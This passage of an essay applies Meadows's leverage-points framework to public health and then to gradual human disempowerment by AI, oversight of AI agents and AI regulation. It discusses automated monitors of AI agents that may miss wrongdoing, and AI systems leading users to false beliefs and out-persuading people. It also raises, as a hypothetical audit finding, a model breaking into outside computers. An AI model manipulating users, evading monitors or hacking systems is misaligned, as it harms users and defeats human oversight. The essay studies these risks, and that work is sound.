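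The conference adopted the Yerevan Pathway, which repeats the call to cut harmful subsidies, increase funding and align national priorities with the framework, according to Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway*. Conservation International's *Subsidy & Incentive Reform Recognized as Necessary Driver of Biodiversity Finance* (2026) welcomed two steps that are more practical: a group of countries that will keep attention on subsidies, and help for ten countries to identify and remove theirs. allAfrica counted nearly $2 billion in new funding. IPBES had estimated the gap in biodiversity funding at $598 billion to $824 billion a year, so the new money would close about a third of 1% of the gap even if governments spent it all in one year.

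In *The Transformation Flower Approach for Leveraging Change towards Multiple Value Creation*, Huntjens, Rinscheid and colleagues (2023) suggest why people agree on words much more readily than on money. They write that leverage points appeal to outside decision-makers, but that these decision-makers still need a diagnosis and actions that people will agree to and carry out. Those who benefit from the present system can often block such actions. For the Dutch food system, they recommend offering farmers and companies several routes to change, so that at least one is attractive.

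### A simpler tool for public health

Public health researchers had already shortened Meadows's list to the five levels of the Intervention Level Framework. In 2022, James Nobles and colleagues in England published the Action Scales Model, which has four levels: events, structures, goals and beliefs. They designed it for people who plan or evaluate local health work and may not be familiar with feedback loops.

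Suppose a town wants fewer children to become obese. A weight-management class responds to events, because it treats children who have already gained weight. Limiting takeaways near schools changes a structure. Asking planners to judge new developments by their effect on health, as well as on jobs and rents, changes a goal. Persuading councillors that weight depends on more than parents' willpower changes a belief. A team can sort its existing plans into these four levels in an afternoon, and may notice that nearly all of them respond to events.

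Because the model is simple, it groups rules, information and street layout together as structures, although they differ greatly in how hard they are to change. A gap at the level of beliefs is also easy to fill with a slogan, as in the English councils' obesity plans. Sorting a plan with the model shows that a team has learned the model's terms, but not that the model changed the plan. Showing that would require keeping the version written beforehand and comparing the two.

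A trial in the Australian state of Victoria provides better evidence on outcomes, though it tested a related approach. Researchers randomly assigned ten communities to begin tackling childhood obesity as a system either in 2015 or four years later. Residents drew causal loop diagrams and chose their own actions. After two years, excess weight had become less common among children in the communities that started early and more common in the others. By 2019 that advantage had gone, so a funder who stopped measuring in 2017 would have reported a success that didn't last. The trial can't show whether deeper actions would have had longer-lasting effects.

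## AI systems that come to hold high leverage points

The funders, councils and governments that took up Meadows's ideas were looking for places to intervene. Some researchers worry that AI systems will come to occupy those places instead, without seizing power. People might let AI systems choose what they read, then draft their laws, then run the research that produces better AI, each time because the system does the job well. People would notice their loss of control only later, when they tried to change their society's direction and couldn't.

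### Harm without an accident or a culprit

This worry is an example of structural AI risk, which is the risk of harm from how AI changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power, rather than from a single accident or misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that the debate about AI concentrated on the last step before a harm, either the person who misused a system or the system that failed. Often the risk would not have been much lower if that one person or engineer had behaved differently, because someone else under the same pressure would have done much the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

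"Leverage Points: Where to Intervene in a Complex System" gives the railways of 1914 as an example. Interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which some historians think helped to start the First World War. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

In their other example, incentives contributed to what looks at first like an ordinary accident. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Most harms mix incentives with carelessness, and sometimes with malice, so it is more useful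 to ask whether any given harm has structural causes than to treat structural harms as a separate category.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave the fullest account of how people could lose influence this way in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They start from the observation that institutions serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people to function. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, a company needs workers, and a culture needs people to write its songs and repeat its stories.

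AI weakens the second reason. If an AI system does a job better or more cheaply, a company that keeps a person in the job loses business to one that doesn't, so people can come to matter less without anyone wanting that.

When an institution stops needing people's work, those people lose bargaining power that didn't come from any law. Suppose a government raises €100 billion a year, €60 billion of it from taxes on wages and the rest from taxes on profits. If a tenth of workers stopped work for a year, the government would lose €6 billion in wage taxes. Then suppose AI replaces half of all paid work, and the government makes up the lost revenue by taxing AI companies' profits. A year-long strike by a tenth of workers would now cost it €3 billion in wage taxes. Workers would still have the right to strike and vote, but the government would have less reason to listen to them.

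Changes in the economy, the state and culture then reinforce one another. Companies that automate have more money for lobbying. A government that depends on their taxes writes rules that suit them, and AI-produced films and news make the arrangement seem normal. Each change makes further automation easier, which forms a reinforcing loop in Meadows's sense. Kulveit and colleagues think it could end in a global and permanent loss of human influence. Making each AI system do what its designers intend would not prevent this, because the designers are under the same competitive pressure.

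Gradual disempowerment is gradual only compared with scenarios in which AI systems take control suddenly. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, compares it to a "slow takeoff", which is slow in the same relative sense.

The strength of the argument depends on how far institutions serve people *because* the institutions need them. Political scientists have long suspected that governments funded by oil revenue are less accountable to their citizens, which would support Kulveit and colleagues. But the evidence is disputed, and Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. Strong institutions may survive long after a government stops depending on its people's work.

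### What AI systems do at each level now

In *From Intelligence to Wisdom*, the blogger s1m0n uses Meadows's list to find places where people could steer AI. The table instead identifies which of those places AI systems could come to hold. Neither Meadows nor Kulveit and colleagues sort AI's role this way, so the mapping is new and as open to dispute as the coding of council plans and research papers.

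| Place on Meadows's list | How people steer from it | How AI systems could come to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Information flows (6) | Editors, experts and friends pass on what they think matters | AI systems select nearly everything people learn |
| Rules (5) | Legislators write rules and officials enforce them | People approve rules and rulings they can no longer judge |
| Self-organisation (4) | Researchers invent new technology and test it | AI systems design, test and release their successors |
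| Goals (3) | Voters, owners and boards decide what an institution is for | Institutions pursue aims that nobody can change |
| Paradigms (2) | People persuade one another | AI systems do most of the persuading |

AI systems also act at the lower leverage points, which the table leaves out. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, mention algorithms whose predictions of house prices influence real prices, which then feed into the next predictions. A house price is only a number, and numbers are low in Meadows's ranking, but there is too little evidence for that ranking to assume that such systems matter less.

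**Information flows.** The Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About a fifth of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary, compared with 15% of visits without one. The summaries may not explain the whole gap, because people may have been searching for different things when one appeared, but after most searches with a summary, people didn't go on to read a source.

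Kolt and colleagues describe how such systems can create reinforcing feedback loops. A recommender system shows people more of what they have already chosen, which strengthens their preferences. AI-generated text ends up on the internet and in the training data of later models, so an early error or bias could grow from one generation to the next. Kolt and colleagues argue that this could happen but don't measure how fast.

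A system can control what people see without controlling what they think. In an experiment with Meta during the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. After three months, those users had seen different content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes had hardly changed.

**Rules.** In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance on stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it later revealed that ChatGPT had written it. People still controlled the rule, because he had picked the problem and his colleagues had voted on the text. Nobody seems to have counted how many laws have been drafted by AI.

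The figures on enforcement are better, at least for one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. People wrote the rules for its AI agents and can rewrite them, but software does nearly all the enforcement. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

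**Self-organisation.** Anthropic also measured how much of its AI research AI systems do. It examined Slack messages and other internal records, and sorted the work on a six-step scale, developed by the nonprofit Epoch AI, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest step, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26% of the work was at that step, up from less than 1% in February according to Mint, or from 1% in March according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. None of the work was fully autonomous.

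This is the fastest change at any of the five levels, but a company measured it on its own product and, as Anthropic noted, used its own models to rate the work. The measurement also comes from a single organisation that builds AI, which is likely to adopt it far sooner than a hospital or a tax office.

**Goals.** There is little evidence that people have handed over goal-setting to AI systems. The news site gentic.news reports that Anthropic compared the next steps chosen by models and human researchers in research sessions. The best model's choice was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing a next step serves a goal someone else has set, and people at Anthropic still chose which problems mattered. The technology site The Decoder reports that Anthropic expects people to keep control of the direction while companies of 100 employees do the work of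 10,000 or more.

In that future, very few people could be setting the direction. If 100 employees direct work that once took 10,000, the other 9,900 lose whatever influence they had through their jobs, even though no AI system gains it. Anyone who says that AI holds a leverage point should first check whether the AI's owners hold it.

**Paradigms.** *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI's persuasiveness with that of 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue, prepared for eight hours on average, and earned bonuses for success. In text conversations, they moved people's attitudes 8.3 percentage points further than a control condition did. AI moved attitudes 4.6 points further than the debaters did, making its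 effect over 50% larger.

The debaters had every advantage except a machine's speed at producing text, so the result is hard to dismiss. Still, changing someone's opinion of one policy is far from changing what a society takes for granted. AI would also have the most effect on a paradigm if many systems pushed the same way, but rival companies and parties could use it to push in different directions.

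AI systems might also all push towards whatever users like. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for cases that risked leading users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but at that rate 100 million conversations could include almost 100,000 of them. Such cases became more common over time, and users rated the riskier conversations more highly. A company that trains its models to earn high ratings could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse.

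### Delegation is not control

Critics can reply that people constantly delegate without losing control, as when a minister asks a civil servant to draft a bill. *Who's in Charge?* accepts part of this objection by distinguishing disempowerment from deference. A patient who follows a doctor's advice because she wants to get well defers to the doctor but still acts on her own values. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, treats it as an open question what would have to be true for people to lose power when AI systems gain it.

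Delegation becomes a loss of control if people can no longer judge the work. The minister controls the bill because she can read the draft, ask another official about it and send it back. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If AI systems write ten times as much code and the company employs the same reviewers, each reviewer must either read ten times faster or approve most of it unread. As more code goes unread, the company would at some point lose control of it, even if the reviewers' job description stayed the same.

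### Owners and voters can take decisions back

AI systems sometimes come to hold high leverage points. From 2016, Australia's government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread their yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, appeared to earn A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming. The scheme then demanded money the person did not owe. Welfare recipients and their lawyers challenged it in court. The government stopped using the method in 2019 and agreed in 2020 to repay A$721 million.

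The arithmetic was much simpler than AI, so the error was easy to explain to a judge, but stopping it still took about three years. Taking a decision back from an AI system also gets harder as people forget how to make it. In Meadows's terms, staff skill is a stock that drains unnoticed and takes time to refill. Suppose an office decides 1,000 benefit claims a week with an AI system, and has enough trained staff left to decide 200. If the minister suspends the system, the backlog grows by 800 claims a week. If new staff need six months of training, the backlog will reach 20,800 claims before they can start. This gives the minister a strong reason to leave the system on, despite having full legal authority to switch it off.

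Owners face a different problem because their rivals may not take decisions back from AI systems when they do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, who said the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and the machine speed of their weapons put it at a disadvantage. His reluctance was probably sincere, but it would not keep people in control if the adversary reasoned the same way.

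### Resistance and slow adoption

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the most developed case against the gradual scenarios. He argues that they include only reinforcing feedback and leave out the balancing loops that would slow it, such as strikes, protests and new laws. Kulveit and colleagues discuss open conflict only briefly, and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain a revolt. Jedlička thinks past disruptions make a smooth loss of influence unlikely. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. He also doubts that people would lose influence everywhere at once, because he expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China, whose laws and institutions differ.

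His examples don't all support his argument. He says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The Hollywood writers he mentions, who went on strike in 2023, won limits on studios' use of AI after 148 days, but they won because the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change. He also argues that early choices about technology become hard to reverse, as they did with the width of railway tracks, which is a reason to worry about gradual change.

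A rough calculation illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. Suppose that each year organisations hand AI systems 20% of the decisions people still make, and people take back 20% of the decisions AI systems make. The AI share then settles at half of all decisions. Now suppose people become less able to take decisions back as they make fewer of them, so that they reclaim 20% a year at the start but only 10% once AI systems make half the decisions. At that point AI systems gain 10 percentage points a year and lose 5, so their share keeps rising towards 100%. But if people reclaim 40% at the start and 20% at the halfway point, the share settles at half again, even though the rate at which people reclaim decisions has also halved.

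Jedlička gives examples of resistance, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why it would weaken, but neither estimates how strong it is compared with the pressure to automate, and both arguments need that estimate. Slow adoption would lower that pressure and give people longer to respond, but the outcome would be the same if resistance faded faster than the pressure did. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from a careers advice organisation, considers the problem potentially very important but reports disagreement over how serious it is.

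### How to tell that a leverage point has changed hands

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence, and they must have no realistic way to get it back. People could still hold formal authority when both conditions are met, so continued elections and board meetings wouldn't show that they were still in charge.

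A failed attempt to change course would be better evidence. Suppose a government tells its benefits offices to treat carers more generously. Within a year, payments to carers rise in offices where staff decide the claims, but stay the same in similar offices where AI systems decide, even after repeated instructions. A failure in one office would prove little, since governments often fail to get what they want from human officials too. A consistent gap between the two kinds of office would suggest that the government could no longer set the goal where AI systems decide.

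For rules, an auditor could mix 100 deliberately wrong decisions into an AI system's output and count how many the human reviewers catch. That count would be more informative than the share of decisions the reviewers reject. Anthropic's monitor blocks one decision in 47,000, which could mean that the agents nearly always behave well or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong.

The share of research that AI leads is not enough to judge whether people still control self-organisation. People could keep control even if that share reached 100%, as long as they could understand the results and stop the work, and they could lose it with the share still at 26% if supervisors gradually stopped understanding what they supervised. A stricter test is whether a company could stop using AI to do research for a month and its staff could still work out, without AI, whether its next model was safe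 to release.

People lose control of information flows when they can no longer discover a system's mistakes without relying on sources that an AI system selects for them. Loss of human influence is hardest to test for at the level of paradigms, because people whose assumptions have changed are usually content with the new ones. Newspapers and television also changed people's assumptions, so a change in assumptions is not by itself a loss of influence.

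None of the evidence so far meets these tests, and most of it doesn't address them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decrease too subtly for anyone to detect before people have given up their authority, and suggests tracking the decreases over long periods. If reviewers catch 90 planted errors one year and 86 the next, their manager may put the difference down to chance. But if the number kept falling by four a year, they would catch only 50 after ten years.

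## What the framework says about reducing structural AI risk

A manager who expected that decline could retrain the reviewers, give the AI system fewer decisions, or change what reviewers have to check. Governments and AI companies faced similar choices in 2025 and 2026. The table sorts their main proposals by which of Meadows's leverage points each one targets.

| Place | Proposal | What it changes | Who can enforce it | Position in December 2026 |
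|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (12) | EU fines and computing threshold | The cost of breaking the AI Act, and which models its strictest duties cover | European Commission | In force |
| Reinforcing loops (7) | Calls to pace AI development | How fast AI speeds up the making of better AI | Nobody | No binding agreement |
| Information flows (6) | Incident reports | What regulators know about failures | European Commission, California | In force |
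| Information flows (6) | Evaluators inside companies | What outsiders know about new models | No regulator | Started at Anthropic, agreed at OpenAI |
| Rules (5) | EU AI Act | What companies may sell and what they must check | European Commission and national authorities | Partly in force |
| Rules (5) | White House accord | Companies' own controls | Nobody outside the companies | First deadline on 31 December |

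The places to intervene are approximate categories. For example, a fine is a number inside a rule, and an audit can be both a source of information and part of a balancing loop.

### Fines, thresholds and postponed rules

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and stricter duties for developers of the most powerful ones. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

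A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million. Suppose proper testing would delay its next model and cost it €1 billion in profit. Skipping the tests would leave it €400 million better off even if it were certain to pay the maximum. If the limit were 6%, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, and a company certain to pay it would do better to wait. This fits Meadows's caveat about parameters, since raising the fine changes the company's decision only if the expected cost exceeds €1 billion. The power to restrict access probably matters more, because losing all its European customers could cost the company far more than 3% of its turnover. As with carbon prices, it is hard to separate the effect of the fine's size from the effects of the rules and monitoring around it.

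The Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Kolt and colleagues report that the computing power used in training grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a developer whose last model used a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about a year and a half, so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but Kolt and colleagues note that AI laws with such mechanisms don't specify what information should trigger a change. They don't necessarily consider this a flaw, because nobody can list every contingency in advance.

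Much of the EU AI Act doesn't apply yet. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that amendments in force since July postponed the duties for high-risk systems, because standards were late and some countries had been slow to set up authorities. The duties now start in December 2027 for AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and the justice system, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in products such as medical devices, they start in August 2028.

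A narrower rule in the same amendments moved faster, banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the ban took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. National authorities enforce it alongside the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and people can also go to court themselves.

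That protects against misuse. The high-risk duties are the part of the EU's law that bears most directly on structural risk, because they require developers to design systems that people can effectively oversee, in places where people might otherwise hand over decisions without noticing. The EU has postponed these duties.

US state legislators have written their own measures, including California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety plan and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The fine alone is unlikely to change such a company's plans, so the law's effect depends mostly on how people use the published information, as it did with the register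 of toxic emissions.

### Incident reports and evaluators inside companies

New information helps only if it reaches someone who can respond. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, just three weeks after its powers took effect. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

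By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter from three nonprofits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those claims.

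Evaluators who work inside a company could do some of that checking. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

An earlier review, separate from this arrangement, shows how such information can reach an outside reviewer without reaching the public. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, at least on well-specified tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did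 so because the evidence could help other developers.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have much stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR estimates the speedup at 1.3 to 3 times, and its best guess is near that threshold. Because of the redactions, METR could not publish most of its reasons, so a regulator would have to trust its judgement about whether Anthropic has reached the threshold.

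OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's offer to evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Nobody can hold OpenAI to that promise because it was voluntary.

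OpenAI itself supports a firmer approach on one point, arguing in *Research acceleration* (2026) that AI companies should have to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI. This rule would make a voluntary flow of information mandatory, and it concerns structural risk more directly than most of the other proposals.

### The White House accord

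OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

Each signatory commits to controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The companies met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They also committed to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for their board committees to have met by then.

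The accord is an incomplete balancing loop because it leaves each company to set the goal and decide the response. It covers detection in some detail, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it specifies no common way of testing and no government-appointed auditor. If an auditor found that a model broke into outside computers in 2 of 1,000 test runs, the company's own standard would determine whether that was too many, and its board would decide what to do. A rival could set its limit at 5. If a law barred the release of any model that did this in more than 1 of 1,000 runs, neither company could release a model with that audit result.

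The administration chose this arrangement deliberately. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Under the accord, the companies meet regularly to develop standards for their own industry, which resembles the trade rules that angered Meadows. Their measures could later become law, and the accord would then be a useful first draft of that law.

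On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. New vocabulary was also the easiest change for foundations to adopt.

### Slowing growth or responding faster

Calls to pace AI development follow Meadows's advice to slow a change rather than respond to it faster. In a 12 September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

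A toy model shows what slowing would achieve. Suppose AI capability doubles at a steady rate and institutions take a fixed time to respond to a new problem. Before they act, capability will have grown by a factor of:

2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Response time | Growth before institutions act |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 8-fold |
| 8 months | 12 months | 2.8-fold |
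| 4 months | 6 months | 2.8-fold |
| 8 months | 6 months | 1.7-fold |

Lengthening AI's doubling time from four months to eight has the same effect as cutting institutions' response time from twelve months to six. Only the ratio of response time to doubling time matters, so the choice between the two depends on which is easier to change. The formula also shows what METR's finding means in practice. If the pace of AI doubles, institutions have to halve their response time to keep AI from growing more before they act.

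The four-month figure comes from METR's chart of the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months on the original chart. The chart doesn't measure influence over society, and a model that can complete tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily have twice the effect on elections or jobs.

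Even as a measure of ability, the figure is limited, because it comes mostly from tasks that a computer can mark. METR's newer tests included tasks that require judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and that the length of these tasks is growing more slowly.

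OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check. In March 2026 its agents completed an estimated 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, so the task length they could handle at these fairly low success rates had at least doubled in seven months. If capability doubles every seven months, it would still grow 3.3-fold during a twelve-month response.

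#### Which is easier to change?

One company can slow down alone, but the effect is limited. Suppose the leading company is four months ahead of its only rival, and both double their capability every four months. The leader then slows to a doubling every eight months, while the rival keeps its pace. After eight months the rival catches up and sets the pace. At the end of a year, the best available model is four times as capable as the best one at the start, instead of eight times. The leader has lost its lead and caused a one-time delay of four months in AI progress. To keep progress slow, both companies have to slow down, which is why campaigners want an international agreement.

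Such an agreement would have to say what the companies should do less of. One candidate, based on METR's report, is using AI in their own research. METR's best guess is that this accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up. If that means four-fifths of the increase, the company's pace without AI help would fall from 2 times last year's to about 1.2 times. In the toy model, this would lengthen the doubling time from four months to nearly seven, and the year's growth would be about 3.5-fold instead of 8-fold. A rule that made companies wait before using a new model for research would directly lower the gain of the loop, but they would have a strong incentive to break the rule and outsiders would struggle to notice.

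Companies can also agree that AI should slow down without doing anything about it. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR was still studying Anthropic's acceleration when Amodei published his essay. Amodei may well have been sincere, but his company still faced competition from other companies.

Response times look easier to change, at least for a government. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models more than five years later. It sent its first questions three weeks after that. Most of the delay came from creating the powers, so a legislature can shorten its response to a future problem by passing a law before the problem arises.

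Faster responses could also backfire, because officials who react to every alarming report might swing between banning too much and too little. Kolt and colleagues still favour acting early on incomplete information. They compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing a border works best before anyone knows how bad the disease is. They warn that checks by individual people may not keep up with widely used AI, so automated checks may become necessary despite their own risks. Automated checks would speed up the response but give AI systems another task.

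### "Leverage points" in papers on AI governance

Several papers apply Meadows's ideas to AI, but they differ in how much their arguments depend on the term "leverage point". Kolt and colleagues use particular feedback loops to draw conclusions about when to intervene. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, proposes that regulators map who makes decisions, where incentives conflict and which loops amplify harm, then look for leverage points in the map and simulate a policy before adopting it. Companies may respond to a rule by moving a risky activity somewhere less visible, and a simulation that included this response could show regulators the problem in advance. Paz complains that people often use "complexity" as a slogan, and they often use "leverage point" the same way.

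*Decoding the Black Box* (Tallam, 2025) names three leverage points for AI governance: transparent data practices, diverse stakeholder involvement, and routine audits. It describes feedback loops in words, including one in which a lender's model marks a neighbourhood as risky, investment falls, and the resulting poverty seems to confirm the rating. But the paper doesn't derive the three points from these loops. They are sensible recommendations that someone could make without Meadows's framework. Tallam also expects them to bring large improvements without much disruption, whereas Meadows expected strong leverage points to meet strong resistance.

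Even a very small mathematical model would help show how often audits are needed. Suppose the error against the neighbourhood grows by 30% each time the lender retrains its model on its own results, and each audit halves the error. If auditors come after every second retraining, the error shrinks by about 15% from one audit to the next (1.3² × 0.5 ≈ 0.85). If they come after every third, it grows by about 10% (1.3³ × 0.5 ≈ 1.10). Whether the audits work depends on how often they happen compared with how often the lender retrains, but a regulator who knows only that audits are a leverage point has no reason to ask about the retraining schedule.

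### The case for modest measures

Meadows's ranking doesn't help much in choosing among the AI proposals. It puts the AI Act and the White House accord at the same level, although the Commission can fine a company under the Act and nobody can impose fines under the accord. It also puts slowing the growth of AI below informing people about AI, although an agreement that actually slowed AI might do far more. Her questions about feedback loops and delays are more useful. Asking them shows that the accord lacks an agreed limit, that METR's evidence didn't reach the people who might act on it, and that having powers already in place makes a response faster.

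The deepest proposals would change what AI companies and governments are trying to achieve, for example by persuading them to stop treating AI as a race. If that succeeded, many other measures would be easier to pass. But nobody can order such a change, and a government that waits for it leaves the present incentives in place. Modest measures can start before rivals agree on anything. They also produce evidence that an international agreement would need, since no country will accept a limit on the pace of AI if it can't tell whether others are complying.

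Critics can reply that modest measures give false comfort. Paz calls this "compliance without control", meaning that companies get better at paperwork while the harm moves elsewhere. Structural risk poses a more specific problem, because auditors working under the accord will look for models that hack into computers or help people make weapons. Every company could pass these audits while people gradually lost influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, because no model would have done anything forbidden.

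This is a reason to choose different modest measures. Regulators could require AI companies to report how much of their research AI leads, how many of the AI's decisions people review, and how many planted errors those reviewers catch. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some figures on how AI contributes to their research, but each uses its own methods. A law could require common definitions and let government auditors check a random sample of the records.

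Stronger regulation may also be more politically feasible now than it was in September. Uuk's newsletter cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, and that the EU has renewed its push for global rules. Transition researchers would advise having a bill ready. The simplest bill would require the audits that six companies have already accepted, along with the reports on research, and name a regulator who can punish false reports.

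The bill would also need a rule for what happens when the numbers get worse. Suppose AI's share of a company's research rises from 26% to 50% in six months, while the number of planted errors its reviewers catch falls from 90 in 100 to 70. The regulator could then stop the company from using new models in its research until the reviewers caught 90 again. This would give the company a reason to train its reviewers before the next test, whatever it believed about the future of AI.
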